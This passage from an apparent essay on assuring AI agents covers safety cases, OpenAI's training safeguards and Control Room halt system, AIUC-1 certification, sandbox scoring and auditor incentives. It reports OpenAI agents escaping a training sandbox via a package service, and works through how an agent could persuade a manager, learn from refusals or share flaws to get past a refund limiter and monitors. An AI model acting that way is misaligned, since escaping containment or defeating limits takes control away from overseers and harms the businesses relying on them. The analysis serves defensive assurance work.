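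This criticism is largely fair, and the York researchers acknowledge that some of the papers do mention development and later monitoring. They are less convincing about extreme harm. They note that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to carry infinite severity, and turn to the British rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Under that rule, a company may stop once further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is too much, so the rule can't determine when to stop until someone puts a bound on the harm. Their own example, a case about deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction, shows how to lay out an argument, but it draws its evidence from published research and doesn't assure any particular model.

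Long (2026), a PhD student in the same York community, doubts in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that the established methods transfer so easily. Long explains that engineers first draw a boundary around the system. If they draw it too tightly, they miss risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. They then usually argue that the system is safe when used as intended in stated conditions. The refund shop can do this if it also covers hostile use. With a much more capable agent, it is hard to know where to draw the boundary. If the agent could talk a manager into raising the cap, the manager belongs inside it, and so does anybody who could talk the manager into it.

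### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28, 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company proposed requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

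The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should attack every service a model could touch during training, including internet caches, and keep transcripts where nobody can alter them. Attacking every service would have directed reviewers to the package service that OpenAI's agents used to get out. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should review each case and that any of them should be able to veto the run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to a finished agent working in a shop.

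By November, OpenAI was using software to enforce its safety case requirement. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that researchers must link every research job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. A central service called Control Room gives each job an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If Control Room goes down, the jobs get no more output. This prevents people from running an agent without a safety case, but it can't assess whether the case is good.

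According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, but reaching that decision can take much longer. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes of a monitor surfacing a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. On those figures, an agent could keep working for an hour and 35 seconds after the monitor surfaced the concern. OpenAI may have shortened the process since, and its September guidelines call for an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. An evaluator could correctly certify that Control Room halts output within 35 seconds, but a safety case would also have to count the hour before the decision.

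OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes four layers of protection and a safety review that takes place before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because it can't yet count on the model to behave well. As it had planned, OpenAI also uses teams of its strongest models to attack the environment. They continuously try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents that OpenAI wants to keep separate from them.

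Unlike a laboratory's one-off test, this gives OpenAI evidence that stays current as its models improve. But a failed escape is weak evidence of security if the attacking models lacked the skill or didn't try hard. OpenAI could check for this by planting weaknesses and counting how many the models report. Finding 18 out of 20 would be decent evidence of effort, though it wouldn't reveal much about kinds of flaw nobody thought to plant.

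The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the September list would put the industry far ahead of where it is now but still wouldn't be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would like a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. Vehicle makers who log every close pass already do this, and OpenAI could adopt the rule with little effort.

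### When developers write their own case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up for the Ministry of Defence.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have caught the danger of fuel leaking near a very hot air duct. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading the reports. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Because people set out to document its safety, they didn't look very hard for reasons to doubt it.

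AI developers face the same temptation under more commercial pressure. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, resigned this autumn and described a culture of "extreme confidence" and "perpetual sprints", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wants AI companies to bring in safety experts from industries that already manage serious risks. The reviewers OpenAI names in its November account are its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board.

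Independent review is the usual reply, but the Nimrod case shows that nominal independence achieves very little. The reviewer needs time, access to the system and the power to stop the project. A reviewer whom the developer pays also has a reason to be lenient, as commercial auditors do.

Making reviewers search for evidence against the case helps more. Before launch, the shop can write down what would refute each claim, then give an outsider two days and a test account to try to make the agent pay out $1,001. The outsider reports every attempt, including the failures, so that others can judge how thorough the search was. Nimrod reviewers with such instructions could have found that a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004. OpenAI's guidelines partly do this by asking for dissents and pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that a run has gone badly and explain why.

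Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to change what their writers look for. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. Renaming safety cases would probably have had less effect than a rule about how reviewers spend their time.

### The cost of doing it again

A thorough safety case is expensive for a small deployment. Ten days of an engineer's time at $800 a day costs $8,000, while a shop with a SIL 1 limiter loses an average of $490 a year. The refund agent's case should therefore fit on two or three pages. The gateway vendor can write the long argument about the limiter once for all its customers, and each shop can check that the argument's conditions hold there.

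A frontier developer faces much higher costs, and most of them recur. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. That is a lot of computing power to use for gathering evidence, but these runs could harm people who never agreed to take part.

A clearly structured safety case reduces the work needed when the deployment changes. If the shop moves to another payments company, it needs new evidence for the routes, the vendor's conditions and the firewall, but it can keep the proof of the limiter. Adding a tool is harder. If the agent can now change delivery addresses, all six claims in the table may still be true while parcels go to thieves, so someone has to repeat the search for hazards before checking the old claims.

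## The case for commercial audits and public scores

Few companies will write even a three-page safety case, and standards bodies haven't finished their requirements for the safeguards around AI agents. Meanwhile, companies are giving agents access to payment accounts. Commercial auditors argue that buyers should get a workable check now and improve it as they learn. Customers can require a check in their contracts, and insurers can require one in their policies, without waiting for national committees to vote.

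Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author has joined the consortium behind one commercial standard, argues that organizations without standards improvise, "usually poorly". That fairly describes how most organizations now choose a sandbox.

### How AIUC-1 works

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Fortune (2025). It publishes AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. In July 2026 it sent its *Response to Consultation* and the latest release of the standard to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. That release has 51 active requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

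A vendor that wants a certificate goes through these steps:

1. The vendor settles with an auditor which agent the audit will cover.
2. The auditor examines the vendor's evidence. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, says this includes production code, configuration and logs.
3. AIUC tests the agent itself, with thousands of adversarial prompts.
4. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.

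An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months. Certification takes four to ten weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, while a Common Criteria evaluation can take years. Vendors can also build on work that a platform has already done. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, claims that agents on its platform may already meet up to 75 per cent of the requirements, according to AiNews' *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*.

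Most of the 51 requirements concern the model's output or the vendor's policies, and about eight concern the components around the model. AIUC divides the controls under each requirement into things a vendor should do and things it may do.

| Requirement | Should | May |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions (B006) | Restrict the agent to approved services, for instance with gateway rules; raise an alert when it tries to go further | Run its code in a sandbox |
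| Tool calls (D003) | Allow only approved tools, check their arguments, enforce rate limits and transaction caps, log every call | Require human approval for sensitive actions |
| Tests of tool calls (D004) | Have outside experts test them at least every three months | |
| Data access (A003) | Limit the agent to data that its task needs | Give each agent a verifiable identity |
| Secrets (A008) | Store credentials securely, for instance by fetching them only when a tool needs them | Remove secrets from logs |
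| Administrator access (B007) | Restrict who can change the agent's tools and behaviour | |
| Deployment environment (B008) | Authenticate callers and encrypt traffic | Isolate the servers that run the model |
| Activity records (E015) | Log what the agent does | |

So a vendor should have a rate limiter, but the sandbox is optional. Those priorities should be reversed for the network limit, one of the refund agent's three limits, because it depends on the sandbox.

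AIUC illustrates its standard with the example of an unauthorised refund. The auditor would check the list of permitted tools, the transaction limits and the records of past calls, and a tester would try to make the agent act outside its scope. These checks should catch a gateway that has no limiter.

An AIUC-1 audit could easily miss a limiter that works badly. The standard calls for "rate limits and transaction caps for autonomous tool use" without specifying the period they cover, whether several gateways share one counter, or what happens when the counter store fails. A token bucket that allows twenty refunds in an hour could satisfy that wording, and so could four gateways that each allow $1,000 a day without sharing a counter.

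Hostile prompts are a good way to test a model's judgement, but the better the model behaves, the less they test the limiter behind it. Suppose AIUC sends 5,000 hostile prompts, and the model responds to one in 500 by requesting a refund beyond the cap. Only ten such requests reach the gateway that enforces the cap. A tester who replaced the model with a script could send the gateway all 5,000. Muruaga did something similar when he inserted an attacker's tool calls after the model's own.

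### What insurance adds

AIUC also arranges liability cover for agent vendors and their customers. It ties the price and availability of that cover to the audit results, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

If insurers base premiums on risk, a shop has a reason to buy a better limiter even when no law requires one. A limiter that fails dangerously once in 100 years instead of once in 10 cuts the refund shop's average loss by $4,410 a year, so an insurer could lower the shop's premium by that amount and be no worse off.

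An insurer can also judge limiters sooner than a single shop can. One shop would wait decades to find out whether its limiter is weak or good, but an insurer that covers 100 similar shops should see about ten failures in a year if their limiters are weak and about one if they are good.

AIUC doesn't have that record yet. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, expects the company to lose money at first while it collects data, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). So for now, its premiums mostly reflect judgements about which controls matter.

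Pooling also works badly when many members have losses at the same time. If all 100 shops use the same gateway, one flaw could cost each of them $49,000 on the same day, or $4.9 million in total. AIUC wants financial authorities to track how many institutions share a model or an agent platform, and it warns that relying on a few assurance providers can itself produce "correlated false confidence". Kvist expects investors in catastrophe bonds to eventually take on losses too large for private insurers, with governments as the last resort.

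### Scoring the refund agent's sandbox

Buyers who can't wait even ten weeks can look up a score. The blogger georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, presents a free method for comparing sandboxes, with scores for 26 products. The method dates from March 2026. It divides a sandbox into seven layers and rates the strength of each from 0 to 4:

- 0 means that nothing enforces a limit.
- 1 means that the agent can get around the limit, as when a program is merely asked to send its traffic through a proxy.
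- 2 means that separate software enforces the limit and the agent can't bypass it from inside, though an operator can change it.
- 3 means that the operating system's kernel enforces the limit and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- 4 means that the hardware enforces the limit, or that the thing to be protected isn't in the sandbox at all.

A separate scale from 0 to 3 measures how finely the operator can set each control. The scoring guide in SharedContext's *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* lists the usual mechanisms with their scores, so anyone can score the refund agent from its design. Suppose the shop runs the agent's code in a Firecracker virtual machine.

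| Layer | Mechanism | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | Firecracker virtual machine | 4 |
| 2. Resource limits | Fixed processor, memory and disk allowance for that machine | 4 |
| 3. Files | Separate disk with none of the host's files | 4 |
| 4. Network | Host's kernel firewall allows connections only to the gateway | 3 |
| 5. Credentials | Broker outside the sandbox adds the payments key | 4 |
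| 6. Action governance | Policy engine and rate limiter | 2 |
| 7. Records | Log of every tool call | 2 |

The guide then works out which of seven threats the sandbox addresses. For data theft, layers 3, 4 and 5 must each score at least 2. The refund agent passes that rule and the rules for the other six threats, so it gets full marks.

But the layer that enforces the $1,000 cap has one of the two lowest scores, and that score is almost no help in predicting whether the cap will hold. Any policy engine that the agent can't bypass gets a 2. The score stays the same if somebody sets the cap at $10,000 instead of $1,000, or if a verifier proves the limiter's code correct. Resource limits don't cover the cap either, because the guide excludes limits on calls to outside services from layer 2. The taxonomy is much more useful for choosing a sandbox for the agent than for judging what the agent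 may do with the tools it reaches from there.

### When the maximum is the wrong rule

georgebuilds found no single product that covers all seven layers, and recommends combining them. To score a combination, a buyer takes the higher strength at each layer. If two products score *a* and *b* at some layer, the combination scores

max(*a*, *b*).

For example, the cloud sandbox E2B scores 1 for credentials and has no control over actions. Warden, a policy tool, scores 2 for both. Together they score 4 in the first three categories and 2 in the other four.

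This rule is sensible when every request has to pass both products. An attacker who beats the weaker barrier still faces the stronger one, provided that installing one product doesn't open a hole in the other. If the products guard different routes, though, the attacker simply picks the weaker route, and the combination is only as strong as

min(*a*, *b*).

Suppose the sandbox's firewall scores 3 and the harness, which runs outside the sandbox, has an unrestricted connection that scores 0. The maximum of the two scores is 3, but a hostile harness can reach any address. OpenAI's package service created the same kind of gap.

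A buyer should therefore draw the routes before combining scores. The guide imposes one check of this kind. A layer that works only because the virtual machine confines the agent can't score higher than the virtual machine.

### Scores from documents and scores from tests

The guide grades the evidence behind each score. "Verified" means that somebody tested the running product. This ranks above source code, official documentation, and inference from indirect evidence such as marketing pages. Scores that rest only on documents, including the refund agent's scores above, are preliminary and need a person to review them.

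TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, reports that almost every published score is based on documentation instead of hands-on testing. A 4 beside a product's name therefore usually means that the vendor describes a design that would deserve a 4. georgebuilds has also marked the first version as awaiting community review.

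Documents may contain little to score. The *2025 AI Agent Index* examined 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 (56 per cent) of its 240 safety-related fields.

The project supplies a free program that tests a sandbox from the inside. It can check whether the agent's code can open a forbidden connection or write to a protected file, and a shop could run it after every change. For the refund shop, it would be least useful for checking the layers that protect its money. The program can't assess credentials if the sandbox contains no secrets, and it can't check a log that the shop keeps outside the sandbox. It tests action governance by trying to access protected files, not by attempting refunds, so someone still has to test the cap by trying to pay out $1,001.

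TechRadar's article points out two more gaps. The taxonomy has no layer for responses to a containment failure, such as a shutdown switch or an automatic key change. Its scores also don't reflect how quickly an alert reaches a person. Both could affect the shop's losses more than the difference between a 3 and a 4.

### Public requirements mostly reach companies

If commercial schemes have gaps, governments could set a minimum standard, but most public proposals so far apply to AI developers or their auditors, not to the gateway.

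Under some proposals, the state would set safety outcomes and license private organizations to certify that developers meet them. Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, licensed bodies would certify AI models and applications, and developers would gain some protection in civil lawsuits. Because an "application" can include the software around a model, a certifier might examine a gateway. But the certificate would cover the whole application, and the bill set no requirements for the gateway itself.

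AB 1405, also introduced in California in 2025, would instead regulate the auditors, by creating a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register could help the refund shop choose an auditor, but the bill wouldn't determine what the auditor has to test. Illinois' SB 315 also appears to work at the company level, with audits aimed at developers of the most capable models.

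On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Nvidia sells the agent safeguards OpenShell and Sentry, but the accord deals with how a company governs itself, so it gives buyers no evidence about either product.

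Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to TheZvi. The name suggests it will focus on developers, but it could also help everyone else by publishing a test suite for tool gateways, since its three founders run more agents than almost anyone.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the legal measure that applies most directly to components, though it probably lets gateway vendors assess their own products. For now, an organization that wants an independent test of its limiter has to pay for one or find a vendor that has already paid for one.

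### Who pays the auditor

Whoever pays for an audit has some influence over the result. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who has followed compliance schemes for years, raises three concerns.

The vendor decides what the audit covers. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so a vendor could certify an agent that only looks up orders and let buyers assume the certificate covers its refund agent too. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient.

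Zeltser's most serious concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. He compares this with credit rating agencies, whose customers were the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes a loss. The argument is good in principle. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar argument for mandatory liability insurance, under which insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments.

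It describes AIUC much less well today. TBPN Digest reports that traditional insurers currently hold the risk on their balance sheets. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) also says AIUC works with large insurers to provide the policies. AIUC could lose its reputation and its insurance partners over a bad certificate, but the insurers would pay most of any resulting claim.

Even a certifier that paid every claim might not be strict about small risks. Suppose it earns $20,000 for a certificate, and approving a weak refund limiter adds a one-in-ten chance of a $49,000 claim that year. The expected claim is $4,900, so the certifier makes money by approving the limiter. Having to pay claims gives the certifier a reason to be strict when possible losses are much larger than the fee and it bears most of them, but not when the people harmed can't make a claim.

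AIUC discloses its commercial interest. It also tells the Financial Stability Board that a vendor's certificate doesn't show that a bank has configured the product properly, and that the bank remains responsible. This is more candid than most sales material, but it doesn't change who pays for the certification.

### The Gujarat experiment

There is unusually good evidence about what happens when someone other than the audited company pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to have their pollution audited every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

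The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half to a new system with four changes:

- The regulator's scheme assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The remaining plants kept the old system. The researchers sent engineers to measure pollution at those plants too, so they could compare the auditors' reports with the chimneys' actual emissions.

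Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their emissions, when 59 per cent actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

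Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than the honesty or skill of particular firms.

The result is directly relevant to AIUC-1 and Common Criteria, where vendors also pay for their own assessments. It doesn't show that software auditors lie as often as Gujarat's auditors did. It also doesn't show that central payment alone would be enough, because the experiment tested several changes together, and the repeat measurements may have mattered just as much.

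A rate limiter suits this package well. Another laboratory can repeat an attempt to pay out $1,001 and get a clear answer, just as another engineer can measure the same chimney. Gateway vendors could pay into a common fund, which would assign laboratories at random and have a tenth of the tests repeated. If a laboratory gains $5,000 in future business from a false pass, and a repeat test always exposes it, the penalty has to exceed

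$5,000 / 0.1 = $50,000

to make cheating unprofitable. Losing accreditation would probably cost more than that. It is harder to check an auditor who approves a vendor's "risk taxonomy", because two honest auditors might disagree about it.

### What the 737 MAX audits missed

Honest auditors can still certify the wrong thing. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated the nose was too high. The software, which Boeing had added to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s, relied on one sensor at a time.

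On aviation's scale of failure effects, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The usual US targets show how much depends on that rating:

| Rating | Maximum probability per flight hour | Can a single failure be enough to cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | Designers normally avoid it |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | No |

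With a "catastrophic" rating, the tolerable failure rate would have been 10,000 times lower, and Boeing could not have relied on a single sensor.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and correct it quickly. In its 2019 safety recommendations, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the sensor failure itself, which set off several other warnings at once. The pilots in both accidents had to work out what was wrong while those warnings distracted them.

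The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved employees of a manufacturer do much of the certification work on its behalf. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and information about how MCAS had changed didn't reach everyone who needed it. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees doing the FAA's work.

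Aviation regulators have good reason to delegate certification work to the manufacturer, whose engineers know the aircraft best. AI regulators will be tempted to do the same, because few people outside the vendors understand an agent gateway well. But the regulator has to keep enough expertise to challenge the hazard rating, and the manufacturer has to report every change that could alter that rating.

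The refund gateway could fail in the same way. Suppose its vendor rates a broken limiter as a minor problem, assuming that staff will notice within five minutes. At $500 a minute, the agent would pay out $2,500 before they stopped it. But if the limiter breaks on a Saturday night and nobody looks until Monday, the agent can empty the $50,000 account in 100 minutes. An auditor paid by a central fund could truthfully report that the limiter meets every requirement for a part whose failure is rated minor. The auditor has to be allowed to question the five-minute assumption to find the mistake.

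## Whether failure rates can be claimed against a capable AI system

Functional safety engineers would give the refund limiter a failure rate, such as one dangerous failure in 100 years. Security evaluators object that such a number means little when the agent it limits may be searching for a flaw. Both groups accept the statistics of testing but disagree about whether an AI agent's requests resemble the requests used in testing.

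### What clean tests can establish

Suppose testers send the limiter *n* requests that it should refuse, and it refuses them all. If each request independently has the same chance *p* of getting through, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still give a clean run 5 per cent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability. To claim that fewer than one request in 10,000 gets through, testers need about 30,000 clean trials. If a single request gets through, they need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. And if the vendor then fixes the flaw, the limiter is a new program and the count starts again.

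The same rule applies to operating time. Claiming a rate of one failure in 100 years requires 300 years of operation without a failure, which 300 similar shops could accumulate in one year.

### Where testing runs out

Safety-critical industries often want very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would expect to run one copy for about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before seeing a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years.

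Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined a shortcut in which engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. For one program, the extrapolation reached the target only after 23 fixes, and finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should expect after a clean run. If the observer starts with no other knowledge and sees no failure for a time *t₀*, the chance of a further clean period *t* is

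t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After one year without failure, a system has a one in two chance of running another year without failure, and a one in ten chance of running another nine. Other evidence helps less than people hope. For example, if a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, then by the same kind of reasoning, the next one has an 11 in 12 chance of success.

These limits are less of a problem for the refund limiter than for an aircraft. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it takes about as long as flying it. The refund limiter might get 100 requests a day, and a test program could plausibly send it 1,000 a second. A rate of one failure in 10,000 years, which falls in the SIL 3 band, is one failure in 365 million requests. Supporting that claim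 takes 1.1 billion trials without a failure, which testers could run in 13 days. They could check the results by adding up the payments.

Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. IEC 61508 takes a similar position. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

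But the 13 days of testing support a claim only about the kind of requests the testers sent. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on the environment it is used in, and that nobody knew how to use a measurement from one environment to predict reliability in another. The refund limiter's environment includes the AI model.

### When the agent chooses its attempts

After the limiter approves the $62 kettle, the number-format bug described earlier lets any request within $62 of the largest amount the limiter can store get past the cap. If testers draw amounts at random from the whole range, about three in a million trigger the bug, so 30,000 tests have a 92 per cent chance of missing it. The testers can then correctly claim that fewer than one random request in 10,000 gets through, but an agent that knows about number formats may try the largest amount first.

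The bound can allow for some difference between the tests and real use. If the agent is at most *k* times as likely as the testers to send any particular request, its chance of getting through on one attempt is at most 3k/n after n clean trials. With k = 100, the testers need three million clean trials instead of 30,000 to claim a bound of 1 in 10,000. But nobody can set an upper limit on *k* for an agent that picks its own requests.

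An agent can also learn from refusals, so its attempts aren't independent. Suppose exactly one of a million possible amounts gets through. An agent that guesses at random and forgets its guesses needs a million attempts on average. If it remembers them, it needs about 500,000. If each refusal also reveals whether the amount was too high or too low, it needs at most 20.

Agents that share findings also undermine evidence pooled from many shops. If the shops use the same gateway, an agent that finds a flaw in it can tell the agents at all the other shops before the vendor fixes it. Because the shops' failures are not independent, years of clean records from them would have given no warning.

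### Claims that allow for an opponent

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system is dependable under all conditions, so a useful claim has to state the conditions it covers. For a claim about withstanding an AI agent, these should include who is attacking and how hard. Security evaluators already grade products by attack potential, and testers can add statistics to this if they count whole attack campaigns instead of single requests.

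In each campaign, a specified AI model gets a fresh copy of the gateway, a fixed computing budget and, say, 1,000 attempts to pay out $1,001. The model can learn from every refusal, but it starts each campaign with no memory of earlier ones. The campaigns are therefore independent, although the attempts within them aren't. If 300 campaigns all fail, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that such a campaign succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. At $200 a campaign, that costs $60,000. Supporting a claim of less than one in 10,000 would cost $6 million, so this method is expensive for very low rates. If deployed agents share a memory, each campaign must include the whole group.

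The claim applies only to the model the testers used. A stronger model might succeed where that one failed 300 times, so the testers would have to repeat the campaigns.

A proof covers every possible request, so there is no need to choose which ones to test. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof can contain mistakes and that it describes a model of the product rather than the product. They thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of none. The arithmetic of the $1,000 cap is a good candidate for such a proof. The remaining doubt is about the proof's assumptions, such as an accurate clock, and testing the limiter's code can't give a failure rate for those.

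The shop can also limit the harm if the limiter fails. Suppose it keeps $3,000 in the refund account instead of $50,000. If the agent defeats the limiter, the shop loses at most $2,000 beyond the cap before somebody refills the account, whatever the probability of failure. A shop that can bear that loss doesn't need a failure rate for the limiter. As before, this works only if the payments company refuses overdrafts. It also doesn't help where a single failure could kill someone, as in a chemical plant.

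### Whether layers multiply

Safety engineers often reach low failure rates by combining safeguards. Suppose the shop's limiter and the payments company's account cap each fail on one attempt in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together on one attempt in a million.

Now suppose 5 per cent of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, such as a wrong currency setting that both layers read. If *p* is each layer's failure probability and *β* is the shared fraction, the chance that both fail is

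βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, this is about 0.000051, or one in 20,000. Common-cause failures, though rare, make the pair about 50 times more likely to fail than an independent pair. Making each layer ten times more reliable would improve an independent pair a hundredfold, but it improves this pair only about tenfold. A third layer that reads the same setting adds almost no protection.

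If each layer fails once per 1,000 attempts, keeping shared failures down to one in a million means that at most 0.1 per cent of one layer's failures can be shared by the other. By the 3/n rule, testers would have to see about 3,000 failures of one layer without the other failing. That would take three million attempts, as many as testing the pair directly. Butler and Finelli argue more generally that, at very low failure rates, showing that layers are independent takes at least as much testing as showing that the whole system works.

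They also show how a test with no joint failures can mislead. If three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If their failures are correlated, the true rate could be once in 100,000 hours, more than 300 times as high, and a year of testing would probably still show no joint failure.

Multiplying the layers' failure rates is even less reliable when the agent can learn from refusals. Suppose each of two layers stops all but one kind of request in 1,000. Without useful feedback, the agent may need a million attempts to find a request that passes both. If it can tell which layer refused it, and can keep what worked on the first while varying the rest, it needs about 1,000 attempts for each layer, or 2,000 in total. An operator can make this harder by returning the same refusal message from both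 layers and stopping the agent after a few refusals.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known test of independence concerns programs that different people wrote to the same specification. Engineers had proposed N-version programming, which runs several such programs and takes a majority vote, in the hope that separate programmers would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

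Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a program they had checked much more thoroughly.

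Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 tests, while only about 126 such tests would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, but the evidence was much stronger than that, since the observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction.

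In the published counts, an average program failed about 700 times in the million tests and an average pair failed together about 13 times, so the shared fraction was roughly 2 per cent. With that fraction, the two refund safeguards would fail together about once in 48,000 attempts. The 5 per cent in the example is more pessimistic, but the experiment used random inputs and nobody was looking for shared flaws.

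Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order.

Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another version is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose 1 per cent of refund requests are hard, each of two limiters fails on a tenth of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each limiter fails once in 1,000 requests, but both fail once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. An agent that learns to send only hard requests gets past both limiters once in 100 attempts.

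### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students said a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They called the programming casual, the acceptance tests too few and the task too small. They also claimed their own experiments had produced different results.

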